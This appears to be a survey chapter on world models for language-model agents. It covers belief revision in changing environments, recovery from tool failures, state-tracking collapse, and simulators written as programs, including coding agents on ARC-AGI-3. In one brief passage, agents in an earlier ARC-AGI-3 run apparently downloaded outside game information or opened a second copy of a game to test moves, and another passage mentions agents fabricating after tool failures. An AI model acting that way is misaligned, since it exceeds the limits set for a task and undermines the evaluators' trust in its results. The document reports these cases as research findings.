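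In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address. The original model wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it ran out of time trying variations. The trained model predicted that the server would reject an unknown address before checking the route, so it added the address to the list of known recipients, which solved the problem.

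These gains are larger and more consistent than those from training on Python traces, perhaps because the recordings are much more like an agent's own work. But the baseline is the same model before the extra training, so some of the improvement may come from additional reinforcement learning of any kind. A control model given the same amount of training on other reasoning tasks would show how much of the improvement depends on learning to predict the environment.

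## Environments whose rules change or grow more complex during use

The rules of some environments change during use, unlike those of the simulated households and shops. Retraining a large model after every change would be slow, so several research groups leave the language model as it is and have the agent write down how its environment behaves and revise that record as it works. The agent then has to notice when a rule it relied on no longer holds.

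### A key that stops working

In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent has 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes, or attempts, and then, without any announcement, only the green key works for the next 20.

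In the easiest version of the task, the agent needs only the right key. Two harder versions add requirements that a language model wouldn't predict. In one, the agent can lift the box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty, so it has to drop the key and close the door behind it. In the other, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent must then empty its hands and toggle the door again to open it.

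EvoBelief, the system they built, writes each belief as a rule that a test could prove wrong:

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

EvoBelief proposes rules that state what the agent should observe if it takes a certain action under a certain condition. For example, if the agent holds the blue key and toggles the locked door, the door should open. EvoBelief proposes a rule when a result contradicts its prediction, or when the answer to an open question would change what the agent does next. It can keep rival explanations and run an experiment to decide between them, after fixing which results would count for or against each. However, experiments use up the agent's limited steps.

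A rule can guide the agent's actions only after evidence from at least two episodes supports it. Counterexamples can narrow the rule, suspend it or, if no support remains, retire it. Ordinary code enforces these conditions, so the language model's output alone isn't enough for a rule to count as true.

In one run of the version with the shut door, an experiment in episode 5 confirmed that toggling the door while holding the blue key opens it. The rule soon failed because it did not include the state of the door, and EvoBelief replaced it with one that required the door to be locked. The new rule guided every plan through episode 20, then failed at the first decision of episodes 21 and 22. EvoBelief stopped counting the old evidence, and the agent was succeeding again by episode 24. In episode 26, an experiment confirmed the same rule for the green key.

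Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a frozen world model, which uses the same language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) but learns no rules, and with an earlier system called WorldEvolver. Each pair of figures gives the success rate before and after the switch, in 60 episodes each:

| System | Right key only (%) | Shut door and empty hands (%) | Two-stage door (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen world model | 48 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
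| WorldEvolver | 20 → 27 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 17 |
| EvoBelief | 83 → 78 | 62 → 95 | 78 → 82 |

The frozen model had learned nothing that could go out of date, so its scores don't show how much the switch hurts performance. They are near zero because of the hidden requirements, which apply both before and after the switch. The mildest version is a fairer comparison, where EvoBelief led by 35 points before the switch and 28 after it. In the shut-door version, EvoBelief rose from 62% to 95%. The first 20 episodes include the time it needed to learn everything, while afterwards it had to relearn only which key works, so the rise doesn't mean that the change made the task easier.

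The researchers had used the layouts for the two harder versions while building EvoBelief. On layouts they had set aside, it solved 69.6% of episodes, compared with 79.2% on the original ones. The frozen model solved 1.3%. EvoBelief did no worse when the researchers renamed every color and room, so its rules don't depend on familiar names.

Without active experiments, EvoBelief solved 0.8% of episodes before the switch and none after it, which was no better than it did with no learned rules. An agent that follows the language model's predictions almost never meets the hidden requirements by accident, so it gathers no evidence about them.

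The experiments also help more directly, because an agent that tries out keys and doors may finish the task along the way. In another test, EvoBelief experimented and learned rules as usual but never carried out a plan based on them. It still solved 57.1% of episodes, against 69.6% for the full system on the same layouts, so most of EvoBelief's advantage over the frozen model seems to come from deliberate experimenting, which the frozen model doesn't do. None of the tests left outdated rules in place, so they don't show how much EvoBelief gains by retiring them.

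### Remembering past results

WorldEvolver, described by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, relies more on memory. It stores every transition the agent experiences. Before predicting the result of an action, it retrieves the five stored transitions with the most similar actions and adds them to the prompt. When a prediction is wrong, a language model writes a rule to prevent the same mistake. WorldEvolver also hides a prediction from the agent if the model gave the prediction's words a low average probability.

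With the Gemma-4-26B model, this raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in SciWorld. Some of the gain probably comes from matching each game's wording, which appears in the stored examples. A measure of similarity in meaning rose much less in ALFWorld, from 67.9 to 80.1 out of 100.

The agents' success rates improved far less than the predictions did. Gemma's best gain was in SciWorld, from 44.4% to 52.2%. GPT-5.4-mini did better with WorldEvolver in two of four tests and worse in the other two, and all four differences could be due to chance. Clearing the memory before each recorded session cut the share of exact predictions in SciWorld from 51.6% to 20.7%, but clearing it before each task lowered the agents' success rate by only about one percentage point. The agents had five attempts at each task and kept their memory between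 attempts, which explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to wrong predictions that did no lasting harm.

Those games have fixed rules. In MiniGrid, WorldEvolver did badly even before the rules switched, so its low scores there don't show that it revises its rules too slowly. Its design gives some reason to expect slow revision, though. Each rule starts with an evidence score of 1, and every relevant observation raises or lowers the score by 1/N, where N is the number of stored rules. The rule stays in the prompt as long as its score is above zero. With 50 stored rules, a rule that has just become false would need 50 more contradictions than confirmations before it left the prompt. WorldEvolver also keeps all its old transitions and selects them by similarity, not age, so it could keep retrieving examples of the blue key opening the door.

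When an environment's rules are fixed, memory of earlier transitions can largely replace explicit rules. In ALFWorld, with GPT-5.4 as the language model, EvoBelief completed 76.1% of tasks and WorldEvolver 61.9%. When Wang and colleagues let both agents look up earlier transitions directly, the scores were 76.9% and 72.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How quickly to give up a rule

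A system that revises its rules quickly stops using false ones sooner, but it can also drop correct ones because of noise. Suppose a correct rule appears to fail in 5% of tests because a server is sometimes busy. A system that drops rules after a single failure has a 64% chance of losing this one within 20 tests (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it waits for two failures in a row, the chance is about 4%. But waiting also delays needed revisions. If an update makes a rule fail half the time, the first system drops it after two tests on average and the second after six.

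The MiniGrid experiments barely test this trade-off because the game has no random failures. When Wang and colleagues let EvoBelief act on a rule after its first supporting observation, it solved 68.3% of episodes, almost the same share as when it waited for the usual confirmation. They report this as a null result and expect noisy environments to require statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

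Misleading evidence can make an agent abandon a correct rule, even without noise. In DiscoveryWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the agent had to find out which soil nutrients make a seed grow. An early version of EvoBelief found the correct rule, then abandoned it after nothing grew in a patch of soil that contained no seed. That version completed none of six tasks. The revised system counts missing growth as evidence only after the agent has planted a seed and waited. With this and two other repairs, EvoBelief completed 9 of 12 new tasks at the normal level and 10 of 12 at the harder one.

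A missing effect can also be the only visible sign that someone has removed a rule. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such removals on ServiceNow, a platform where companies write their own business rules. The agent first learned hidden rules by editing records and watching what else changed. The researchers then modified one rule without telling the agent, later added another, also unannounced, and finally switched off, again without notice, a rule that recalculated an item's total when its quantity or unit cost changed.

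All three language models in the study updated the modified rule and discovered the new one, but none dropped the removed rule, even though the agent could read a list of active rules that no longer included it. The study removed only one rule, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. Still, an agent has little reason to retest a rule that every past observation supported. Despite this error, the written rules predicted changes better than an agent that looked up the rules again for each question, scoring 81.8 against 74.0 on a measure of overlap between predicted and actual changes.

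More capable models also have trouble with unannounced changes. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), eight models chose actions in invented cases from finance, healthcare and other fields. The models could test cases of their own to learn the hidden rule that determined the best action. Partway through, the researchers replaced one factor in the rule and reversed the effect of another.

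Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. Removing the change raised the eight models' scores by 6.2 points on average and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 14.7, but barely affected GPT-6 Sol's. After the change, DeepSeek repeated more of its earlier tests than the other two models did but was less accurate about what had changed, so checking old knowledge more often wasn't enough by itself.

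*Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) recommends deactivating doubtful rules instead of deleting them, so the system can restore them later. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) suggests linking each rule to the interactions that support it. EvoBelief already does both. This makes a hasty revision easier to undo, but the agent has to act without the rule until the system restores it. None of these studies varied noise and the speed of revision together, so they can't show how quickly an agent should give up a rule.

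### Finding another way after an error

Agents sometimes fail even when they are clearly told that something has changed. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a benchmark of 830 database questions, which the agent answers by searching a library of 4,450 functions for the ones it needs to call. Each question has at least two solutions that share no functions. The benchmark disables a function the agent tries to use and returns a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

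| Model | Correct without failures (%) | Correct with a disabled function (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 |

The agent wrongly expected the first function to work, but it couldn't have foreseen the failure. After the error message, its main problem was finding an alternative. In 53–66% of the failed attempts, the agent's searches never returned a function it needed. In another 12–26%, the function appeared in the results but the agent didn't use it. When the prompt listed just three functions, all of them relevant, Qwen 2.5 did only slightly worse with the failures than without them, so it could evidently act on the error message when the prompt listed an alternative.

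These models are now about two years old, and the study left a detailed test of reasoning models to later work. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in seven mostly newer models, including GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5. Tool failures lowered success in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 points. MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 91.2% to 71.1% on telecom support tasks. The test was deliberately severe. Each tool call had a 40% chance of failing or returning bad data, with at most five such faults per task, so some of the loss may have been unavoidable.

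Chen and colleagues also gave a 4-billion-parameter model a memory that records how often agents recover from each kind of error with each tool. The memory, together with a fixed list of alternative tools and advice on when to retry, raised the model's success rate when failures occurred from 20.1% to 36.9%. But a memory based on counts gives old and recent results equal weight. If agents had recovered in 18 of 20 episodes and a tool then broke for good, ten more failures would lower the recorded recovery rate only from 90% to 60%.

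Agents notice explicit errors more easily than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but plausible wrong values in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they recognized wrong values.

An agent can notice an error and still respond badly. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that agents treat permanent failures as temporary and keep retrying with small changes. They may be ignoring the feedback or wrongly predicting that the next call will work. Asking an agent to predict the result before each retry would help distinguish the two. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that reflection alone doesn't make recovery reliable.

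### More to keep track of

An environment can also become harder even if its rules stay the same, for example when a software project gains services that depend on one another. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) argues that agents fail abruptly when this complexity reaches a critical level.

The researchers tested agents on three simulated tasks: moving objects between containers, navigating locked rooms, and combining tools that need one another's results. They varied the size of the state the agent had to track, from 5 to 40, and how strongly its actions depended on that state, from 1 to 6. After each action, a language model updated a structured description of the state, which the researchers compared with the simulator's true state. They considered the state lost once the agreement between the two, averaged over several recent steps, fell below half.

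In the object task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at size 5 and never at size 20 or above. Across the three tasks and two models, the agent lost track of the state before its first invalid action in 71–78% of the failed runs near this boundary between success and failure. Both happened at the same step in 22–26% of these runs, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. The agent lost track of the state a median of two steps before the invalid action.

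This is good evidence that the state description usually deteriorates before the agent attempts something impossible. Planning may already have been flawed by then, because an agent can choose a legal action that makes no progress toward the goal. The evidence also doesn't prove that the faulty description caused the failure. Replacing the description with the true state after every step, a form of teacher forcing, would test that.

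The evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker. In the object task, Haiku's state descriptions were on average 84% accurate three steps before the first invalid action, then 68%, 51% and 39%. This looks more like a fast accumulation of errors than a sudden collapse. Compounding errors can also make success rates drop steeply. If a task needs 40 correct updates and errors are independent, per-step accuracies of 99.9%, 98% and 90% give success rates of 96%, 45% and 1.5%. Task length also had a significant effect in the study, as expected if errors accumulate.

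The choice of tasks also favored the conclusion. Song and Cai selected the object task for their main tests partly because pilot runs showed a drop of at least 20 points between neighboring difficulty levels. The finding is more credible because the other two tasks showed broadly similar patterns without meeting all the selection criteria. But a drop between sizes 10 and 20 could still be gradual. A finer series of tests put Haiku's boundary at about 14.

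Song and Cai's claim that stronger models reach the boundary later doesn't fit all their results either. The estimated boundary was 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini but 15.6 for the larger GPT-4o. They claim only a transition within the range they tested, not a phase transition in the physical sense.

The tested agents relied on a language model to update the state after every action, whether their decline was sudden or gradual. Ordinary software with the correct rules could do this without copying errors.

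## World models written as programs: what they repair and where they fail

A program world model is only as accurate as the rules a language model wrote into it, so a developer needs a way to find mistakes in those rules before an agent plans with them.

### Writing, replaying and repairing a simulator

One of the games Lehrach and colleagues invented for their tests is a kind of chess on a 5×5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tiebreak. If both generals are still on the board after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins, whereas the original game would end in a draw.

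Suppose a language model has to write a simulator of this game from a few recorded games and a description that leaves out the tiebreak. The simulator might then contain these lines:

```python
if state["moves"] == 100:
    return [0, 0]    # a draw
```

Ordinary software replays the recorded games through this program, giving it each recorded state and action and comparing its output with what really happened. If one recorded game reached move 100 with five pieces against three, the recording says `[1, -1]`, a win for the first player, and the program returns `[0, 0]`. The software sends this mismatch to the language model and asks for a corrected program. A good correction would count the pieces:

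```python
if state["moves"] == 100:
    lead = count(state, 0) - count(state, 1)
    return [1, -1] if lead > 0 else [-1, 1] if lead < 0 else [0, 0]
```

This repeats until every recorded step matches or the limit on corrections is reached. A planner then uses the program to choose moves, often through Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many sequences of moves inside the program and tries moves more often if they have led to good results. With the corrected program, the planner can find that capturing a piece on move 98 wins the game, whereas in the first version the same capture appears to lead to a draw.

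Two systems from 2024 established this approach. WorldCoder, by Tang, Key and Ellis, writes several candidate programs from an agent's experience and keeps them in a tree. It usually repairs a candidate that is already accurate or that it has rarely tried to repair. Dainese and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to guide how the programs were written and repaired. Lehrach and colleagues extended the method to two-player games with chance and hidden information.

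### What a correct program repairs

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of using a language model in three small simulated worlds. One of them is a software project in which shipping features builds up technical debt, and debt causes bugs. A 7-billion-parameter model received the rules in writing. All 24 rollouts of 20 steps were exact when the model turned the rules into a program, but none were when it used the same rules to predict each next state itself.

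The program for the software project also handled a coverage shift. When values were ten times larger than usual, it was still right every time, while the accuracy of a small neural network trained on 10,000 recorded transitions fell from 50% to 0%. A line such as `bugs += debt // 4`, which adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the bug count, works the same way for a debt of 80 as for a debt of 8.

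Planning improved too. An agent that used the program to look three steps ahead scored 7.5, the same as one that planned with the true rules. An agent that used the language model's own predictions to look two steps ahead scored 0, worse than the 3.8 earned by acting at random. Some of the model's replies were unreadable, and the software treated those as "nothing happens", so wrong predictions may not explain the whole loss.

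The comparison with the neural network is somewhat unfair, because the network had to work out the rules from examples, while the language model was given them in writing. When Schwoebel and colleagues gave the language model only examples as well, its programs got 43% of the test transitions right instead of 100%. They did equally well with values ten times larger, where the network again scored 0%. Expressing the rules as code therefore helps with unfamiliar values even when the code is partly wrong, but more than half of the original program's accuracy came from being given the written rules.

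### Programs that agree about the past

Replaying recordings rules out only the programs that disagree with them. In the software project, suppose bugs increase by the debt divided by an unknown number k, rounded down. If the debt never exceeds 3 in the recordings, programs with k = 4, k = 5 and k = 6 all fit them perfectly, because each predicts no new bugs. When the debt reaches 4, the program with k = 4 predicts one new bug and the other two still predict none. Each additional rule that the recordings leave undetermined multiplies the number of programs that fit them.

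A larger language model can't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the data. Schwoebel and colleagues tried models of up to 30 billion parameters on the same kind of random recordings, and none did better than 43%. They then gave an agent 108 candidate rules and let it choose the actions for which the remaining rules' predictions differed most. The agent deliberately built up debt and identified each of five hidden rules, after about 11 steps on average. Random actions left two of the five unresolved.

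For a rule that recordings either contain or don't, Aguilar Martín calculates the risk directly. If a share r of random games reveals the rule, the chance that N recorded games all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ

The tiebreak decides about 2.5% of random games, since most end earlier or with equal numbers of pieces. A sample of 40 recorded games therefore has a 36% chance of including none that the tiebreak decides. With five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues recorded, the chance is 88%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 180 games.

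In Aguilar Martín's measurements, games between planners reached the move limit, where the tiebreak applies, at least four times as often as random games did. Because of this coverage shift between test and use, a program can pass the replay test on random games and still be wrong in positions that matter to the planner that uses it.

Aguilar Martín measured the effect of the missing tiebreak in 2,400 games between a planner whose program lacked it and a planner with the true rules. The planner with the faulty program scored 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both planners had the true rules. The faulty program was right about more than 98% of the states its planner visited.

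The full method gave a similar result. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from a description without the tiebreak, and nine of them passed the replay of 40 games. The tiebreak decided none of the games recorded for those nine. Their planners scored 34.5%, even lower than the hand-made version, probably because some of the programs had other faults.

If the recordings do contain the tiebreak, replay exposes the error, but the language model may still not repair it. Aguilar Martín gave two sizes of GPT-5.4 up to 200 recorded games and let them revise their programs, and none of the 120 resulting programs included the tiebreak. When the written rules mentioned the tiebreak, the first program was already correct. Aguilar Martín concludes that the language model translates written rules into code instead of inferring rules from the recorded games.

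That conclusion holds for a model that receives a batch of recordings and a few chances to correct its code, but not in general. Coding agents that can run their own analyses and choose what to try next have inferred the rules of games without being given any description.

In a very small game, a program can be checked in every position. Aguilar Martín tested a program for tic-tac-toe in all 5,478 positions that can occur and found no mismatch that could affect a planner. The 5×5 chess game has far too many positions to test them all.

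### Unfamiliar games and hidden cards

Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games, four of which they had invented so that no language model could have seen them in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs from each game's full rules and five recorded playthroughs. It wrote correct programs for the five games without hidden information, two of which were new. Planners that used these programs played about as well as planners with the true rules, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when it chose its moves directly.

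This is good evidence that a language model can turn unfamiliar rules into working code, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar environments in general, where nobody supplies the rules.

In a card game, the program must also handle cards the player can't see. Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write an inference function that proposes a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards, from what one player has seen and done. The simulator replays this history, and a test checks that the replay produces the same observations the player had. During training, the recordings either revealed the hidden cards afterwards ("open deck") or never did ("closed deck").

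Complicated rules were harder to model than unfamiliar ones. For the new game Quadranto with an open deck, the language model needed an average of six calls to write programs that predicted every test transition correctly. Gin rummy is well known, but its scoring has several stages that depend on one another, and after 500 calls the programs still predicted only 75% or 79% of test transitions correctly (the paper gives both figures).

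The closed deck made it harder to tell good programs from bad ones, and programs that fit the recorded games could again be wrong on new ones. For a bargaining game, the inference functions passed every test on the recorded games but only 67% of the tests on new games.

Lehrach and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games. The agent had a poor model of gin rummy but still won, largely because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move.

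Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon to show how badly an inference function can fail after passing its tests. The function was wrong only in situations that random play almost never reaches. It passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games, then lost every game it was used to play. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed four errors. This precaution is worth taking because it takes little extra work, but it requires someone who can already play the real game well, and Beacon was designed so that a competent player always reaches the situations the function gets wrong.

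### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goals. An agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, ideally in few moves. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the number of human actions divided by the number of agent actions, squared and capped at 100%. An agent that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 scores 25%.

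In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (May 2026), Rodionov had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write a simulator of each game while playing it. Rodionov told the agent to replay all its past moves after every change to the simulator and check that each predicted screen matched the recorded one exactly, and regularly prompted it to replace special cases with simpler general rules. A separate tool carried out the agent's plans one move at a time and stopped as soon as the game differed from the prediction.

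The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, scoring 58.1% on average, and eight with GPT-5.4, scoring 41.3%. It played each game once, starting from an empty workspace, with no game-specific information in its prompts or tools. In an earlier version of the test, one agent appears to have downloaded outside material about a game, and another seems to have opened a second copy of a game to test moves. Rodionov blocked both methods and excluded those runs.

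The May agent combined several ideas, so its success didn't show which of them helped. Rodionov's July study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four variants of a simplified agent. The textual variant kept a written description of the game. The executable variant also had to maintain a simulator. The simplification variant added the prompts to make the simulator simpler, and the verification variant added exact replay, along with templates and testing tools. These are the average scores on the 25 public games:

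| Model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Comparing the textual and executable agents isolates the effect of requiring an agent to maintain a simulator, not the effect of using code, because the textual agent could also write and run short scripts. The requirement raised the score in one setting and lowered it in three, by as much as 7.7 points. For GPT-5.5, maintaining the simulator seems to have taken effort away from playing the game.

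This is the cleanest comparison because only the simplification prompts differ. The prompts raised the score by 3.4 to 8.4 points in three settings and lowered it by 2.9 points with GPT-5.4 at high effort, the weakest setting. Repeated rewriting may lower the score when the agent hasn't yet learned how the game works.

Verification scored highest in every setting, beating simplification by 0.6 to 8.6 points. But this step introduced exact replay, a fixed simulator structure and ready-made tools together, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. With tokens weighted by price, the verification agent also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many as the textual agent.

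Chance may explain the smaller differences, because each agent played each game only once. In one game, the verification agent scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort and 100 with GPT-5.4 at the same effort. A difference that large in one game changes the average over 25 games by almost 4 points. Using a better model or more reasoning raised the score of every variant, so that effect is much more certain.

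In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest effort setting, the verification agent completed all 183 levels and scored 98.8. The textual agent also completed every level and scored 96.0 at less than a third of the cost. At the next lower setting, the verification agent again completed every level, while the textual agent left five unsolved. A strong enough model can evidently manage these games without maintaining a simulator, though the verification agent still used fewer moves.

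None of these experiments used held-out games. The 25 public games are meant as an easier demonstration set, and GPT-5.6 Sol was released after them, so it may have learned about them in training. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' names from the agents, which makes recall harder, but a model could still recognize a game by its appearance.

### Scores on games the models haven't seen

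ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, uses two harnesses to test models on unpublished games. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a score of 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With that harness and reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so comparing it with the 99.9% would mix the effect of a better model with the effect of better memory.

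The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's 99% in Rodionov's follow-up. That run differed from the one that scored 7.8% in its games, but also in nearly everything else, including the coding tools and the memory of earlier moves. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reports 38.3% for the model after changing two general settings that preserve its reasoning and summarize old context. Much of the gap between 7.8% and 99% could therefore come from memory alone. Running Rodionov's agents on unpublished games would show how much of the gap comes from familiarity with the published games.

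These scores weaken the case for requiring a simulator in games of this size. The two harnesses are described as preserving notes or reasoning, and neither description mentions a program that simulates the game. A model that remembers what it has learned can apparently do very well without one, although the scores don't show what a verified simulator would add on the same games.

Familiarity with a type of game may also help a model on games it hasn't seen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle, which used common mechanics, before making a move. It scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

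### Training on many small worlds

A correct program can also produce training data, since it labels every example it generates. Schwoebel and colleagues call training on data from many such programs "world-time compute". In their main generated set, each world is a medical specialty with its own diseases and symptoms. The program picks a disease, shows some symptoms and labels the example with that disease as the correct diagnosis. After training on 60 specialties, a model with 0.5 billion parameters improved from 37% to 66% on 20 others. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 78% to 81%, a gain that could be due to chance.

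The new specialties were only a mild coverage shift from the old ones. The prompt listed the typical symptoms of each disease, so the model had to apply a new table of symptoms in a way it had already practiced. That skill is useful, but it did not require the model to discover a rule.

The paper's most emphasized result comes from List Functions, a collection of tasks in which a model sees a few examples of a list being changed and must work out the rule. A model trained on 128 of these tasks solved 40% of 60 others, compared with 6% for a model trained on the same tasks with random answers. People wrote these tasks, so the result doesn't test whether programs written by a language model make good training data. Each "world" is also a single change from one list to another, with no sequence of actions.

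The 34-point difference overstates the benefit of training, because training on random answers can make a model worse than no training. In another experiment in the paper, an untrained model solved 35% of List Functions tasks, and training on corrupted examples cut this to 3%. In the main comparison, the untrained model scored 0%, but only because it wrote out its reasoning where the test required a bare list. If it had answered with only the list, the gain from training might have been closer to 5 points than to 34. This is a rough estimate, because the two experiments may have used different tasks and prompts. The paper doesn't compare the trained model with an untrained one that answers in the required form.

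The held-out List Functions tasks use new rules, but they share a format with the training tasks and all involve short changes to a list. Training showed little or no benefit when the tasks had less in common. Training on 200 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark by the same organization, raised the score on other puzzles from 3% to 5%. Training on 21 classic algorithms didn't help with eight others, although the model did so badly on those that a small effect would have been hard to detect. Practice on a programming problem in four languages didn't help with the same problem in a fifth.

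A model that learns from an exact program still makes its own errors. Schwoebel and colleagues trained one model on single steps and another on final results, using the same simulated worlds. On rollouts of the length used in training, the single-step model scored higher, 70% to 58%. On longer rollouts its errors built up, and it scored lower, 68% to 75%.

### Too many rules, and the same mistake every time

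The software project and the other small worlds have only a few rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write a program with four interacting rules, the program was right on every test step. Accuracy fell to 53% with eight rules and to 15% with sixteen. Larger models can surely handle more, and a developer can divide a big program into smaller ones, but a much stronger model also had a limit, as the trouble with gin rummy shows.

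Randomness is less of an obstacle, because a program can include a random draw. In a simulated queue where a customer should arrive 30% of the time, the accepted programs came within 1.2 percentage points of that rate. Environments are harder to model when their results depend on something no short program could contain. A search engine's reply depends on millions of pages, and a photograph must be converted into a list of objects before a rule can apply to it. By contrast, code can directly read the screens in ARC-AGI-3, which are grids of 64 by 64 cells.

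When a library update or some other change alters the environment's dynamics, someone can correct the affected line of the program without retraining anything, but only after a mismatch between predicted and actual results reveals the error. Rerunning the faulty program doesn't help, because it gives the same answer every time.

Writing several simulators and comparing them can help catch errors. In a test with 30 programs, Schwoebel and colleagues found that whenever a program disagreed with the majority, the majority was right. This works only if the programs make different mistakes. All 120 programs that Aguilar Martín collected from the incomplete rules lacked the tiebreak, so at move 100 they would all have voted for the same wrong answer.

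An agent can also keep checking the simulator while it acts, as Rodionov's May agent did by stopping at the first unexpected screen. This catches errors that neither replay nor a vote would find, but only after the agent has taken the action.
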